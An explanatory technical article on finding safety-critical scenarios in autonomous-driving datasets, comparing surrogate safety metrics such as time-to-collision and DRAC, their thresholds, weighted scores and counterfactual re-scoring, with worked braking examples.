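# Finding safety-critical driving scenarios: surrogate safety metrics and counterfactual re-scoring

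## What counts as a safety-critical scenario, and why recordings hide it

Scenario mining means searching recorded traffic for short stretches that matter to the safety of an automated vehicle. Developers collect thousands of hours of driving, too much for people to study closely, so they have a program score every stretch and then examine the highest-ranked ones. The score is usually based on surrogate safety metrics, which are computed from motion and indicate closeness to a collision even when none occurred. The best known is time-to-collision (TTC), the time until two road users would touch if both kept their present motion. Counterfactual re-scoring changes part of what somebody did, for example by having a driver fail to brake, and then recomputes the score. Whether it is better to score the recorded motion or an altered version depends on what the recordings contain and how the searcher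 defines danger.

### What a recording contains

A driving log is the raw record, mainly laser scans and camera images, from a vehicle carrying sensors. That vehicle is called the ego vehicle, and it is usually the one whose safety is in question. Software finds the other road users in the scans and links their positions over time into tracks. A trajectory dataset consists of these tracks and a map, cut into short pieces called scenarios. *SafeShift* (Stoler, Navarro and colleagues, 2023) defines a scenario as the tracks of every observed road user, the map, and some task information, such as whose movements a prediction program has to forecast. Each scenario is split in time into a history, which the program may use, and a future, which it must predict. Someone searching the dataset has both parts.

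Much of the open research relies on three datasets. The Waymo Open Motion Dataset, from the robotaxi company Waymo, covers 574 hours of driving in six US cities. Ten times a second, it records a box with each road user's position, heading and dimensions, along with a velocity and a flag for moments when the sensors had no valid measurement (Ettinger, Cheng and colleagues, 2021, *Large Scale Interactive Motion Forecasting for Autonomous Driving*). The map includes lane centers and boundaries, road edges, stop signs, crosswalks, speed bumps and the state of the traffic signals. Each scenario lasts 9.1 seconds. In the forecasting task that *RetroMotion* (2025) describes, models predict up to eight seconds of motion from one second of history.

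*Argoverse 2* (Wilson, Qi and colleagues, 2023) is a similar collection of 250,000 scenarios, also from six US cities. Each scenario lasts 11 seconds, five to observe and six to forecast. The tracks don't include box dimensions, so anyone computing when two bodies would touch has to assume a size from the type of object. The third collection, nuPlan, is for testing planners, the software that decides where the vehicle goes next. *Towards learning-based planning* (Karnchanachari, Geromichalos and colleagues, 2024) describes its 1,282 hours of recordings from Las Vegas, Boston, Pittsburgh and Singapore, which are labeled with 73 types of scenario.

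In *ScenarioCharacterization*, Navarro, Duan and colleagues (2026) converted all three datasets to one format and drew 5,000 scenarios from each, using 6-second pieces of nuPlan. A typical Waymo scenario in their sample had about 49 vehicles and 3 pedestrians, compared with 33 vehicles and 21 pedestrians in a typical nuPlan scenario.

### Why so little happens in them

"Much of driving is boring," Wilson and colleagues write, and the other dataset builders agree. Ettinger and colleagues say that vehicles usually drive straight at constant velocity. Crashes are especially rare. *Simulating the Unseen* (Li, Cao and colleagues, 2025) gives the US fatality rate for 2023 as 1.26 deaths per 100 million vehicle-miles, or one in about 79 million miles. The three datasets together hold some 2,600 hours of driving, which is about 65,000 miles at an assumed average of 25 miles per hour. A collection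 of this kind would have to be more than a thousand times larger before we could expect it to include a single death.

Milder events are more frequent but still uncommon. Johnsson and Laureshyn (2022), in *Identification of evasive action in traffic interactions and conflicts*, studied video of one Spanish intersection where turning motor vehicles cross the path of cyclists. One day of video contained 417 encounters. About six weeks contained 142 conflicts, defined loosely as any breakdown of smooth traffic that suggested reduced safety margins. If that one day was typical, fewer than one encounter in a hundred became a conflict. Navarro and colleagues found the driving datasets similarly uneventful when they computed the deceleration rate to avoid a crash (DRAC), the constant braking a follower would need to avoid hitting what is ahead. DRAC was zero for 60 to 80% of the pairs of the ego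 vehicle and another road user.

How the data is collected also matters. The nuPlan drivers were told to drive naturally and safely, and the team left out night and heavy rain because both degrade tracking. Waymo and Argoverse selected their scenarios from much larger stores, but they selected for interest, which is not the same as danger. For Waymo, Ettinger and colleagues searched for merges, lane changes, unprotected turns and encounters with pedestrians or cyclists. They also searched for close proximity and high acceleration, which are closer to what a safety engineer wants. For Argoverse, Wilson and colleagues scored each track on object type, motion, map complexity, surrounding road users and relation to the ego vehicle. They checked the scores against forecasting errors and found that high-scoring tracks were harder to predict.

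### Four things a searcher may want

Suppose a car traveling at 14 meters per second (about 50 km/h) is 48 meters behind another traveling at 6 meters per second. If neither changes speed, they will collide in 6 seconds. Three drivers could respond to this same situation in different ways, producing three very different recordings.

- A driver who never looks up produces a **collision**.
- A driver who looks up after 4.5 seconds, with 12 meters left, and brakes at 4 meters per second squared ends up 4 meters behind the other car. TTC falls to about 1.4 seconds on the way. This is a **near miss**: no contact, but a closeness that anyone can measure in the recorded motion.
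- A driver who eases off at once, losing 1 meter per second each second, settles in 16 meters behind, and TTC never drops below 5.6 seconds. This is a **proactive maneuver**, an early and mild action that removes a danger before any metric registers it.

The fourth category is scenes that are merely busy or hard to predict, such as a crowded crossing where everyone moves slowly and gives way. Such a scene may be exactly what the developer of a prediction model needs, even if nobody in it came close to harm. A search that selects for density or unusual movement will return many of these scenes.

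Stoler and colleagues argue that a search for safety-relevant scenes should include proactive maneuvers, since a program can learn defensive driving from them. But a recording of the third driver looks like a recording of ordinary traffic. Navarro and colleagues use the term latent criticality for situations that are unremarkable as recorded but could have become critical under plausible changes of behavior. The term covers more than proactive maneuvers. Every driver who stops behind a queue at a red light would have hit someone by not stopping, and few people searching for critical scenes would want all those stops. Which scenes count as latently critical therefore depends heavily on which changes of behavior are considered plausible.

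There is also no sharp line between a near miss and a danger that someone averted early. *Outline of a Causal Theory of Traffic Conflicts and Collisions* (Davis, Hourdos and Xiong) ranks the severity of a conflict by the smallest evasive action that would have prevented a collision. In the example, all three drivers start at the same severity, since braking at about 0.7 meters per second squared is enough at the outset, but they end differently. After 4.5 seconds of inattention, the braking needed rises to 2.7 meters per second squared.

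### The traffic conflict was always a what-if

Road safety researchers had too few crashes to study long before automated vehicles. In 1968 Perkins and Harris began to study drivers' evasive actions instead, which *From traffic conflict simulation to traffic crash simulation* (2018) identifies as the origin of the traffic conflict concept. A 1977 workshop in Oslo settled on a definition that is still widely used: two or more road users approach each other so closely in space and time that there is a risk of collision "if their movements remain unchanged". *A Unified Probabilistic Approach to Traffic Conflict Detection* (Jiao, Calvert and colleagues, 2024) concludes from this that any conflict could become a collision, and that every collision was a conflict until nobody could prevent it.

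The definition depends on what would have happened if the road users' movements had remained unchanged, which a camera cannot record once someone brakes or swerves. *New Traffic Conflict Measure Based on a Potential Outcome Model* (2019) classifies drivers by what would happen with and without an evasive action. A "safe" driver avoids the crash either way, a "doomed" driver crashes either way, a "normal" driver crashes only without the action, and an "incompetent" driver crashes only with it. A recording of a driver who braked and did not crash fits the safe and normal types equally well, because it shows only the outcome with braking. Telling them apart requires a model of how the vehicles would have moved if the driver had not braked.

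Researchers have also disagreed about when a conflict takes place. Johnsson and Laureshyn use a distinction that Güttinger drew in 1982. Under the first definition, the conflict precedes the evasive action and may or may not end in a collision. Under the second, it is the near miss that remains after the evasive action, when a collision is no longer possible. All three drivers in the example had the same conflict under the first definition, but the gentle driver had none under the second. Automated studies have mostly followed the second by taking the lowest TTC of an encounter. Johnsson and Laureshyn attribute this to convenience, because the lowest value in a series is easier to find than the moment when someone began to react. The technical report ISO/TR 21974-1 has a broader definition than either, which includes crashes, situations that required an evasive maneuver, and "unsafe proximity"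 alone. *Framework for a Conflict Typology Including Contributing Factors*, by Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, adopts this definition for Waymo's safety work.

TTC at any instant is the time until two road users would collide if both continued as they were. DRAC assumes instead that the follower brakes at once. Surrogate metrics like these therefore rely on hypothetical futures, as counterfactual re-scoring does. The two methods differ in where the hypothetical begins, whose behavior it changes and how far it runs.

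| Measure | Where the what-if begins | Whose behavior it sets | How far it runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| TTC | Anew at every recorded instant | Both road users keep speed and heading | Until contact, if there is any |
| DRAC | Anew at every recorded instant | The follower brakes, the one ahead carries on | Until the follower has stopped closing in |
| TTC at the start of evasive action | At the moment when someone first reacts | Both carry on as before | Until contact, if there is any |
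| Re-scoring with constant speed | At one chosen moment | One road user; the others keep their recorded paths | To the end of the recording |

The gentle driver shows why the starting point matters. TTC and re-scoring both assume that the car holds its speed, but TTC is recalculated every tenth of a second from a car that has already slowed a little. The first value is 6 seconds, which is correct but which hardly any search would flag, and the driver's slowing affects every value after that. Re-scoring holds the car at 14 meters per second throughout, so contact occurs after 6 seconds, within the eight-second future, and the scene goes to the top of the list. *HERMES* (2026), a study of conflict prediction at intersections, notes the corresponding weakness of TTC, which can miss hazards that are not yet visible in the current motion and can raise false alarms when someone is already taking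 evasive action.

A what-if can change the behavior of either party to a conflict. Kusano and colleagues distinguish the initiator, who first does something surprising, from the responder, who has to deal with it. In one of their examples, a driver brakes suddenly for a child entering the street and a tailgater hits the car from behind. The driver in front is the initiator, although the law would typically blame the tailgater. A search that slows the tailgater's reaction would find different scenes from one that makes the driver in front brake harder. The longer a what-if runs, the less believable it is that everybody else repeats their recorded path. Karnchanachari and colleagues call this repetition log replay. They also offer reactive agents, simulated vehicles that respond to what others do, and report that these reduce false collisions.

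### What the flagged scenarios are for

The scenarios that a method selects form its flagged set, which people use in three ways. It can serve as a test set. Stoler and colleagues, for example, held back the highest-scoring fifth of their scenes to test prediction programs on them. It can also guide training, which can penalize a program's errors on high-scoring road users more heavily than its errors on the rest. Finally, it can supply recorded scenes as templates for harder variants in simulation.

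That last use is close to inventing scenarios. *CounterScene* (2026), for example, picks out a vehicle that yields, removes its safety margin, and lets the scene continue into a realistic crash. *Navigating the Edge with the State-of-the-Art Insights into Corner Case Identification* (Shimanuki, Nascimento and colleagues, 2025) reviews 110 studies of rare, high-risk situations, of which 25 only identify them, 30 only generate them and 32 do both. Much of the identification happens in simulators, so probably fewer than 57 of the studies search real recordings.

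Invented scenarios can cover situations that no fleet has met, but they are less realistic. Stoler and colleagues regard generating scenes that match real ones in realism, frequency and difficulty as an open problem. Searching recordings yields real roads, traffic and behavior, but only in situations that someone happened to record. Counterfactual re-scoring involves some invention, since it makes up one trajectory to compute a score. When the purpose is to find scenarios, that trajectory is used only to rank the scenes, and the flagged set still consists of traffic that really took place.

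## Scoring a recorded scenario with surrogate safety metrics

To score recorded scenarios, a program pairs the road users in each one, computes one or more metrics for each pair at every instant, and keeps the pair's worst value for each metric. It then either compares this value with a threshold or combines several values into a score, and ranks the scenarios by the result. The choices made at each step strongly affect which scenarios rank highest.

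### From tracks to worst values

A typical Waymo scenario has 49 vehicles and 3 pedestrians, which form 1,326 possible pairs. Only 51 of these include the ego vehicle. At ten instants a second for 9.1 seconds, computing one metric takes about 120,000 evaluations for all pairs, but fewer than 5,000 for the ego vehicle's pairs. The toolkit that Navarro and colleagues released can do either, and their own analysis uses only the ego vehicle's pairs. That makes sense for measuring danger to the ego vehicle, but it misses a near-collision between two other cars in front of it.

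Some metrics mainly describe the behavior of one of the two road users in a pair. Glasmacher, Krajewski and Eckstein (2022), in *An Automated Analysis Framework for Trajectory Datasets*, therefore compute DRAC and time headway (how many seconds a follower is behind the vehicle ahead) twice for each pair. They built their framework for recordings of traffic from above, and SafeShift later borrowed its weights.

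The usual summary of an encounter is its worst value, meaning the lowest TTC or the highest DRAC. Westhofen, Neurohr and colleagues (2022), in *Criticality Metrics for Automated Driving*, list the mean, the median, a quantile and the sum as alternatives, and think it too early to call any of them the best. A single bad frame can set the worst value. Time-exposed TTC instead counts the seconds that a pair's TTC is below a threshold, and time-integrated TTC also accounts for how far below it falls. The review's online catalogue, *Criticality Metrics* (Westhofen, 2026), rates both as more reliable than plain TTC because adding up over time smooths out fluctuations. However, both require choosing a threshold first.

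### Six metrics and where they apply

In the table, the gap is the distance from the follower's front bumper to the leader's rear bumper, and each difference is the follower's value minus the leader's.

| Metric | Formula | Unit | Valid situation |
|---|---|---|---|
| TTC | gap ÷ speed difference | s | Car following, while the follower is faster |
| Time headway | gap ÷ follower's speed | s | Car following, whether or not the gap is closing |
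| DRAC | (speed difference)² ÷ (2 × gap) | m/s² | Car following, while the follower is faster |
| Modified TTC | first time t at which speed difference × t + ½ × acceleration difference × t² = gap | s | Car following with braking or acceleration, such as stop-and-go traffic |
| Post-encroachment time (PET) | moment the second road user enters the shared area − moment the first leaves it | s | Crossing paths, once both have passed |
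| Difference in time to a conflict point | difference between the two road users' values of distance to the point ÷ speed, at its smallest | s | Crossing or merging paths, before either has passed |

The formula for TTC covers two vehicles in one lane. More generally, TTC is the time until the predicted positions of two road users first coincide, and it is infinite if they never do. Westhofen and colleagues point out that it is infinite in many intersection scenes when the prediction treats road users as points, because even if their paths cross, the two points are unlikely to reach the crossing at the same instant. Giving each road user its real outline helps, and it also changes the TTC values. In *Beyond 1D and oversimplified kinematics*, Li, Anis and colleagues (2023) compared TTC along a single line with a three-dimensional version and found differences of about 20% for values below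 1.5 seconds and as much as 300% for larger ones.

Of the four car-following metrics, only headway detects a driver following closely behind another at the same steady speed. TTC is infinite then, and DRAC is zero. Definitions of headway differ. Foretellix's *Introduction to Safety Metrics*, the documentation of a commercial testing tool, defines headway as the time from front bumper to front bumper and calls the front-to-back version in the table "time gap". For a 4.5-meter car at 15 m/s, the two differ by 0.3 seconds.

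Modified TTC handles the case where the leader has just started to brake. Suppose two cars are traveling at 20 m/s, 20 meters apart, and the one in front brakes at 4 m/s². At the first instant, TTC is infinite because the speeds are still equal, but modified TTC, which accounts for the braking, is 3.2 seconds. Westhofen and colleagues give a version of DRAC that also includes the leader's acceleration.

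PET involves no prediction. Salah, Li and Wang (2026), in *From Roadside Sensing to Risk-Informed Safety Control*, a review of roadside sensing, note that it can be calculated only after the encounter is over, which is too late for a warning. This is not a problem when searching recordings, because the whole encounter is available. But PET is undefined when both road users are in the shared area at once, or when one of them does not reach it before the recording ends.

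The difference in time to a conflict point is the predicted counterpart of PET. Its original form requires a map with a marked crossing or merging point. Glasmacher and colleagues removed this requirement by taking every point that both road users' bodies covered along the paths they actually drove, and keeping the smallest time difference. They look at most 5 seconds ahead. They also skip pairs whose paths meet at less than 20 degrees in towns or 2 degrees on highways, since headway already covers one vehicle following another.

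### Where the thresholds come from

Published thresholds for TTC range from 1 to 4 seconds. Westhofen's catalogue traces 1 second to Hayward (1972), 1.22 seconds to Junietz (2018), 1.5 seconds to El-Basyouny (2013) and Sacchi (2016), and 3 seconds to Autey (2012). *Description metrics for traffic interactions* (Adjenughwure, Huertas Leyva and colleagues, 2021), a report for a European road safety project, recommends 1.5 to 4 seconds, based on van der Horst's 1990 work. Salah and colleagues describe 1.5 seconds as common.

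Two recent sources give some support for treating a TTC of 1.5 seconds as the point below which interactions become unusual. In *InterScenes* (2026), a dataset for validating automated driving, the median lowest TTC was 0.97 seconds in interactions that involved a takeover, when a person takes control from the driving system, and 2.99 seconds in ordinary interactions. *Latent Class Logit Kernel Framework for Surrogate Safety* (2025) applied extreme value theory, a statistical method for rare events, and put the start of the extreme range at 1.57 seconds. However, 1.5 seconds does not seem to be the point where drivers respond most strongly. The same study estimated that drivers' behavior is most sensitive to a further drop in TTC at 0.8 or 1.1 seconds, depending on which part of the data it used. One value also doesn't suit every road. Jiao and colleagues observe that a TTC of 3 seconds could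 be dangerous at highway speed and harmless between two drivers cooperating on a lane change.

Far fewer thresholds are available for modified TTC than for TTC. *Latent Class Logit Kernel Framework for Surrogate Safety* obtained 1.10 seconds for one variant, using the same method and data that gave 1.57 seconds for TTC. Applying the 1.5-second TTC threshold to modified TTC may therefore flag a lot of traffic that is not extreme.

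The thresholds for headway come from traffic law. According to Westhofen's catalogue, which cites Junietz, Germany recommends 1.8 seconds and fines drivers below 0.9 seconds. Sweden recommends 3 seconds and fines below 1 second, while Austria recommends 2 seconds and fines below 0.4 seconds. These are rules about acceptable driving, and a headway just under the limit does not mean a crash was close.

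DRAC thresholds vary by use. Adjenughwure and colleagues recommend 3.3 to 3.4 m/s², from Archer (2005) and Guido (2011). The catalogue lists 3.4 m/s² for sorting scenarios (Huber, 2020), 5 m/s² in the United Nations rules on emergency maneuvers by automated lane-keeping systems, and 6 m/s² for automatic emergency braking (Stellet, 2016). Users should also check which DRAC formula a threshold was set for. Adjenughwure and colleagues describe DRAC in words as the speed difference divided by the closing time. This matches the formula in the table if the closing time is the time spent braking, but gives a value twice as large if it is TTC.

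The thresholds for PET vary most. In the catalogue, Várhelyi (1998) treats less than 1 second as critical and more than 2 seconds as normal, and Peesapati (2018) sets the threshold at 1.5 seconds. Adjenughwure and colleagues also call 1 to 1.5 seconds critical, but note that some studies found that thresholds of 5 to 6.5 seconds matched crash records better, and that a US program for analyzing simulated traffic defaults to 5 seconds. Salah and colleagues cite a general limit of 6 seconds, from Singh (2024). Limits this long are awkward for driving datasets, whose scenarios last only 6 to 11 seconds. The type of road user also matters. According to Jiao and colleagues, a 2-second PET could easily lead to an accident between cars but is not unusual among cyclists.

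The usual threshold for the difference in time to a conflict point is 3 seconds. It comes from *INTERACTION Dataset* (2019), which describes a collection of interactive driving from several countries, and *Continual Interactive Behavior Learning With Traffic Divergence Measurement* (2022) adopts it. Both papers count two vehicles as interacting when the difference is 3 seconds or less, which is a much weaker claim than that they are in danger. *InterScenes* also reports a stricter threshold of 1 second. In its own data, 24.2% of cases fall below 3 seconds and 11.6% below 1 second, compared with 5.9% and 2.6% in nuScenes, a general driving dataset.

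### Two drivers who stop in time

In two example cases, a car approaches a stationary queue, brakes at a constant rate, and stops 10 meters short of it. In case A, the car is on an urban road and the driver brakes gently. In case B, the car is going faster and the driver brakes twice as hard, though still much less hard than in an emergency stop.

| | Case A | Case B |
|---|---|---|
| Speed when braking starts | 15 m/s | 25 m/s |
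| Gap when braking starts | 85 m | 114.2 m |
| Braking rate | 1.5 m/s² | 3 m/s² |
| TTC when braking starts | 5.67 s | 4.57 s |
| **Minimum TTC** | **3.65 s** | **2.58 s** |
| **Maximum DRAC** | **1.32 m/s²** | **2.74 m/s²** |

The minimum TTC follows from the braking rate *a* and the gap *r* that remains once the car has stopped. A car at speed *v* needs another v²/(2a) meters to stop, so its gap to the queue at that moment is r + v²/(2a). The queue is stationary, so the speed difference is simply *v*, and

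TTC = gap ÷ v = r/v + v/(2a).

As the car slows, the first term grows and the second shrinks. Their product is always r/(2a), and two positive numbers with a fixed product have the smallest sum when they are equal. This happens at v = √(2ar), where each term is √(r/(2a)). The minimum is therefore

**minimum TTC = √(2r/a).**

With r = 10 meters, this gives √(20/1.5) = 3.65 seconds in case A and √(20/3) = 2.58 seconds in case B. The minimum comes late in the braking, after about 6.3 seconds in case A, when the car has slowed to 5.5 m/s, and after about 5.7 seconds in case B, when it has slowed to 7.7 m/s.

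The formula no longer contains the starting speed. Case B has the lower TTC only because its driver brakes harder, and a driver who braked at 3 m/s² from 15 m/s and stopped at the same place would have the same TTC of 2.58 seconds. To bring TTC down to 1.5 seconds while still stopping 10 meters short, a driver would have to brake at 8.9 m/s². That is slightly more than the 8.45 m/s² that Adjenughwure and colleagues give as the average maximum deceleration of a vehicle.

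For DRAC, by contrast, the same gap gives a × v²/(v² + 2ar), which is largest at the highest speed. DRAC therefore peaks when braking starts, at slightly below the driver's actual braking rate, and falls to zero as the car stops. Modified TTC has no value during the braking in either case, because a car that keeps braking at that rate never reaches the queue.

Neither case crosses the 1.5-second TTC threshold or the 3.3 m/s² DRAC threshold. A search with a TTC threshold of 3 seconds would flag case B, which spends 3.1 seconds below that value, and a search with a threshold of 4 seconds would flag both. All of these thresholds appear in the literature.

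The metrics can also rank scenarios differently. The formula for minimum TTC also works for a moving leader if *v* is the speed difference and *r* is the gap left when the speeds match. For the inattentive driver in the earlier example, who braked at 4 m/s² and ended up 4 meters behind a slower car, the minimum TTC is 1.4 seconds. That near miss is clearly worse than case B by TTC but slightly milder by DRAC, with a peak of 2.67 m/s² compared with 2.74 m/s² for case B.

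### Combining metrics into one score

Because the metrics disagree, many searches use several at once. One method is to count one metric only when another meets a condition. In an example for urban intersections from Westhofen's catalogue, the required acceleration counts only when the two road users would arrive at the same point at nearly the same time. The more common method is a weighted sum, whose weights must put seconds of headway, seconds of TTC and meters per second squared on a common scale.

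Glasmacher and colleagues give a headway of 1 second a score of 1 and scale the other metrics to match. Headway contributes 1 ÷ headway, TTC contributes 2 ÷ TTC, and DRAC contributes one fifth of its value. They cap each contribution at 2 so that errors in the data cannot dominate. A one-second headway therefore counts as much as a TTC of 2 seconds or a required braking rate of 5 m/s², even though a one-second headway is only at the threshold for a fine in Sweden and 5 m/s² is emergency braking under United Nations rules.

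They concede that such scores tend to be subjective. As a check, they asked 24 people with a background in automated driving or automotive engineering to rate the amount of interaction in 20 aerial images, on a scale from 0 to 10. The ratings agreed better with the score than with a simple count of interacting road users, whose correlation with the ratings was 0.34. But ratings of the same image varied widely, spanning 6.7 points on average. More importantly, the raters were asked about interaction rather than danger, so the study provides no evidence that the weights rank scenes by danger.

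Stoler and colleagues took over these weights in SafeShift, where the score of a scene comes about as follows.

1. Invert any metric for which small values are dangerous, so that TTC becomes 1/TTC and larger always means riskier.
2. For each road user, take the maximum over time of each individual feature, such as speed, acceleration, jerk (the rate at which acceleration changes) and departure from the speed limit. Multiply each maximum by its weight and add them up.
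3. Do the same for each pair of road users with the metrics they share, including headway, TTC, DRAC, the difference in time to a conflict point, and actual collisions.
4. Add to each road user's individual score the scores of all pairs that include them.
5. Sum over everyone in the scene, giving less weight to road users who stay far from those whose movements the dataset marks for prediction.
6. Divide by the number of road users.

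Inverting TTC gives the most weight to very small values. A drop in TTC from 1 second to half a second adds as much to 1/TTC as a drop from infinity to 1 second, whereas a drop from 4 seconds to 3 adds very little. Each maximum is taken separately, so the values can come from different moments. In case A, DRAC peaks more than six seconds before TTC reaches its minimum, but the pair score combines the two as if they had occurred together.

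Summing over pairs tends to give higher scores to road users with many neighbors. Ten neighbors at a TTC of 4 seconds contribute 5 points through TTC, while one neighbor at half a second contributes 4. The final averaging step keeps crowded scenes from scoring high only because they contain many road users, but it also removes most of the effect of a single serious conflict when fifty other people are driving or walking normally. The distance weights reduce this loss if the conflict happens near a marked road user and increase it if the conflict happens elsewhere.

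With the exchange rates above, and using only TTC, DRAC and headway, the score for the car and the queue is 0.55 + 0.26 + 0.27 = 1.09 in case A (the terms are rounded) and 1.71 in case B. The near miss scores about 3.7, so the order is sensible. But nearly half of that score comes from headway. A driver who follows another at the same speed, half a second behind, scores 2.0 and ranks above case B.

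Stoler and colleagues set no cut-off values for the metrics because they wanted to avoid relying on empirical decisions. But the weights are also empirical decisions, and without a ceiling a single tiny gap can outweigh everything else in a scene. They found mostly weak correlations between the features, which suggests that the sum does not count the same thing many times over. However, the two versions of the conflict-point metric, one for the paths of other road users and one for places such as crosswalks and stop signs, were fairly strongly correlated.

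The newer toolkit by Navarro and colleagues keeps the structure of this score but clips each feature at a limit before adding it. For DRAC the limit is 20 m/s², and fewer than 5% of pairs reach it. Clipping stops DRAC from growing without bound as the gap approaches zero. But the limit is well above 12.7 m/s², which Adjenughwure and colleagues give as the upper end of a vehicle's available braking. A DRAC between these two values means either that braking could no longer prevent a crash or that the gap was measured wrongly. The score still rises with DRAC across this range, even though braking is equally inadequate throughout it.

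The toolkit also recalibrates the weights and limits for each dataset from the values observed there, and it adds a multiplier for encounters with pedestrians and cyclists. Recalibration helps a developer find the most unusual scenes in one dataset, since a fixed limit might be reached constantly in dense traffic and almost never in light traffic. It is less suitable for comparing datasets, because a score of 10 may not mean the same thing under two calibrations. This limitation applies to Navarro and colleagues' finding that Waymo's data has the longest tail of high scores, which they connect with its denser vehicle traffic.

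In the Waymo results, scores for individual behavior are most common near 4 and extend past 15, while scores for interaction are most common near zero and are mostly below 5. A ranking by the combined score therefore partly reflects who drove fast or accelerated hard, whether or not anyone else was nearby. Someone looking for conflicts can rank by the interaction score alone, which the toolkit reports separately.

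Ranking scenes still requires choosing a cutoff. Stoler and colleagues took the top fifth, flagging roughly 35,000 of about 170,000 Waymo scenes. This makes the size of the test set predictable, but it always flags one scene in five, however safe the traffic was. A fixed threshold such as 1.5 seconds can flag nothing in a quiet collection, and it would discard both case A and case B, whose drivers were less than six seconds from hitting the queue when they began to brake.

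## Where scores of recorded motion miss or misrank danger

A higher TTC threshold would catch both case A and case B, but moving the threshold helps with only some of the ways that scores of recorded motion go wrong. A score can miss a danger that a driver removed early, a car that follows another closely at the same speed, or a conflict between crossing paths. It can also rank harmless traffic above all of these.

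### Early braking removes the evidence

Suppose we vary only the point where the driver starts to brake in case A, where a car at 15 m/s stops 10 meters short of a stationary queue.

| Gap when braking starts | Braking rate | Minimum TTC | Maximum DRAC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 47.5 m | 3 m/s² | 2.58 s | 2.37 m/s² |
| 85 m (case A) | 1.5 m/s² | 3.65 s | 1.32 m/s² |
| 160 m | 0.75 m/s² | 5.16 s | 0.70 m/s² |

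The hazard is the same in every row, since a driver who never braked would have hit the queue at 15 m/s. If braking starts at a gap *G*, stopping *r* meters short takes a rate of v²/(2(G − r)). With this rate, the earlier formula becomes

minimum TTC = (2/v) × √(r(G − r)),

which rises with *G*. The score therefore depends on how late the driver reacted, and the driver who reacts earliest leaves the least trace.

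Simulated driving provides some evidence of how much danger an evasive reaction can hide from a safety score. *Which Trajectory Is Safer?* (Luo, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) compared several scores on 6,630 simulated trajectories that ended without a collision, correlating each score with the hardest braking or swerving by either party. TTC calculated from the paths the vehicles went on to take had a correlation of 0.006, because once someone has evaded, the paths no longer meet and there is nothing to score. TTC calculated by projecting each vehicle forward from its current motion reached 0.27, so projection recovers part of the evidence. This test provides little information about mild actions, since it ranks scenes by how hard somebody braked or swerved.

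A practitioner can check a dataset for this failure by searching for drivers who slowed noticeably as they approached a slower or stopped road user while every metric stayed on the safe side of its threshold. Another sign is that nearly every flagged scene contains hard braking and hardly any contains a hazard that someone handled well.

### Following at the same speed

TTC is infinite and DRAC is zero whenever the follower is no faster than the leader, however small the gap. Lu, He and colleagues (2021) encountered this problem in *Performance evaluation of surrogate measures of safety with naturalistic driving data*, when they compared six metrics on 85 rear-end conflicts, all but one of them near misses, from a US study of everyday driving. They divided the events into 28 high-risk and 57 milder ones by how hard and how abruptly the driver braked, then set each metric's threshold so that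 it identified all 28 high-risk events.

This took a threshold of 4.5 seconds for TTC and 0.35 m/s² for DRAC. Lu and colleagues omit the factor of 2 from DRAC's denominator, so their threshold is equivalent to less than 0.2 m/s² in the formula used earlier. They trace the extreme DRAC value to a single event in which two cars were traveling fast at almost the same speed, and they report the same pattern for TTC.

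Ruling out misses made the selection nearly useless. Precision, the share of flagged events that belonged to the high-risk group, was about 0.35 for the six metrics, compared with 0.33 if all 85 events had been flagged. Lu and colleagues point out that they ruled out misses without trying to limit false alarms, so a searcher who accepted a few misses could do better.

Some metrics avoid the problem by assuming that the leader will brake. *A Short-Term Storytelling Framework for Understanding Surrogate Safety Measures* (2025) reviews the motion that ten metrics assume. One of them, time-to-collision with disturbance, which Xie proposed in 2019, assumes that the leader brakes as hard as it can while the follower keeps a constant speed. For two cars traveling at 30 m/s, 20 meters apart, the time to collision is 2.4 seconds if the leader brakes at 6.8 m/s². The potential index for collision with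 urgent deceleration (PICUD), one of the six metrics that Lu and colleagues tested, assumes that both cars brake, the follower after a reaction time. With a reaction time of one second, the follower in this example needs 10 meters more than it has to avoid a collision.

A simple check for this failure is to list the pairs that never have a finite TTC and sort them by headway. If many have headways below a second, the search has left them out without evidence that they are safe.

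### Turning, crossing and merging

The basic TTC formula also assumes that both road users move along one line at constant speed. *Beyond 1D and oversimplified kinematics* (Li et al.) tests it on two simulated collisions. In the first, a following car at 6 m/s accelerates toward a car moving at a steady 5 m/s. At the start, the formula gives 17.4 seconds, but the cars collide after 6.2 seconds. In the second, a car steers into its neighbor's lane, and a sideways version of the formula gives 20.2 seconds when the true value is 4.7 seconds.

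Both errors make the situation look safer than it is. They shrink as the cars approach, but at the 1.5-second threshold they still exceed 0.25 seconds in the first case and 0.2 seconds in the second. The "true" times come from a detailed vehicle model with fixed steering and wheel torque, so the experiment shows how large the error can be but not how often it occurs on real roads.

Two-dimensional metrics can still miss danger outside rear-end events. *Learning collision risk proactively from naturalistic driving data at scale* (Jiao, Calvert and colleagues, 2025) tested several on real crashes and near-crashes. One was a two-dimensional TTC, which takes the smaller of the values along and across the direction of travel. For rear-end events, it could catch 80% of the dangerous periods with a precision of 0.93. No threshold let it catch 80% for the 93 crossing and turning events, the 29 merging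 events, or the 31 events with pedestrians, cyclists or animals. These groups are small, but the difference is large. Turning traffic changes course and speed, while the metric assumes that both road users will keep theirs constant.

PET is a useful check here because it involves no prediction. If two road users passed through the same area within a second of each other but their TTC never fell to a worrying level, the TTC formula probably handled the geometry incorrectly. Another warning sign is a flagged set made up almost entirely of rear-end conflicts when the data is full of intersections.

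### The list depends on the choice of metric

*A Diversity Analysis of Safety Metrics Comparing Vehicle Performance* (Singh, Weng and colleagues, 2023) is the largest comparison of metrics on the same data. The study, funded by the US road safety regulator, covers 33 metrics published between 1967 and 2022, in up to 51 variants, for the simple case of one car behind another on a straight road. It uses drone recordings of German highways (the highD dataset) and data from tests of driver-assistance systems that include collisions and near misses (the VICE dataset).

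For metrics that output only "safe" or "unsafe", agreement was how often two metrics had the same output for the same moment. For numerical metrics, it was how often both ranked a pair of moments in the same order.

| Average agreement between two metrics | highD (ordinary driving) | VICE (with collisions and near misses) |
|---|---|---|
| Same verdict on a moment | 0.73 | 0.92 |
| Same order for two moments | 0.52 | 0.66 |

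The metrics agree least on ordinary driving, which makes up most recordings. Part of this disagreement is harmless. In highD, the follower closes in at more than 2 m/s in only 10.9% of moments, so many comparisons are between two safe moments, and their order doesn't matter to someone who examines only the top of the list.

The metrics disagreed about which of five cars in VICE was the most dangerous. Car 7 had the highest collision rate. Car 5 spent the most time with a TTC below 3 seconds, at 20.3% of moments compared with 16.5% for car 7. A statistical method that estimates the probability of leaving a set of safe states ranked car 6 last. The choice of metric would have changed which car a developer investigated.

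A combined score can still misrank danger if its weights are poorly chosen. Most of the features that Stoler and colleagues combine are only weakly correlated, so the ranking depends heavily on the weight given to each.

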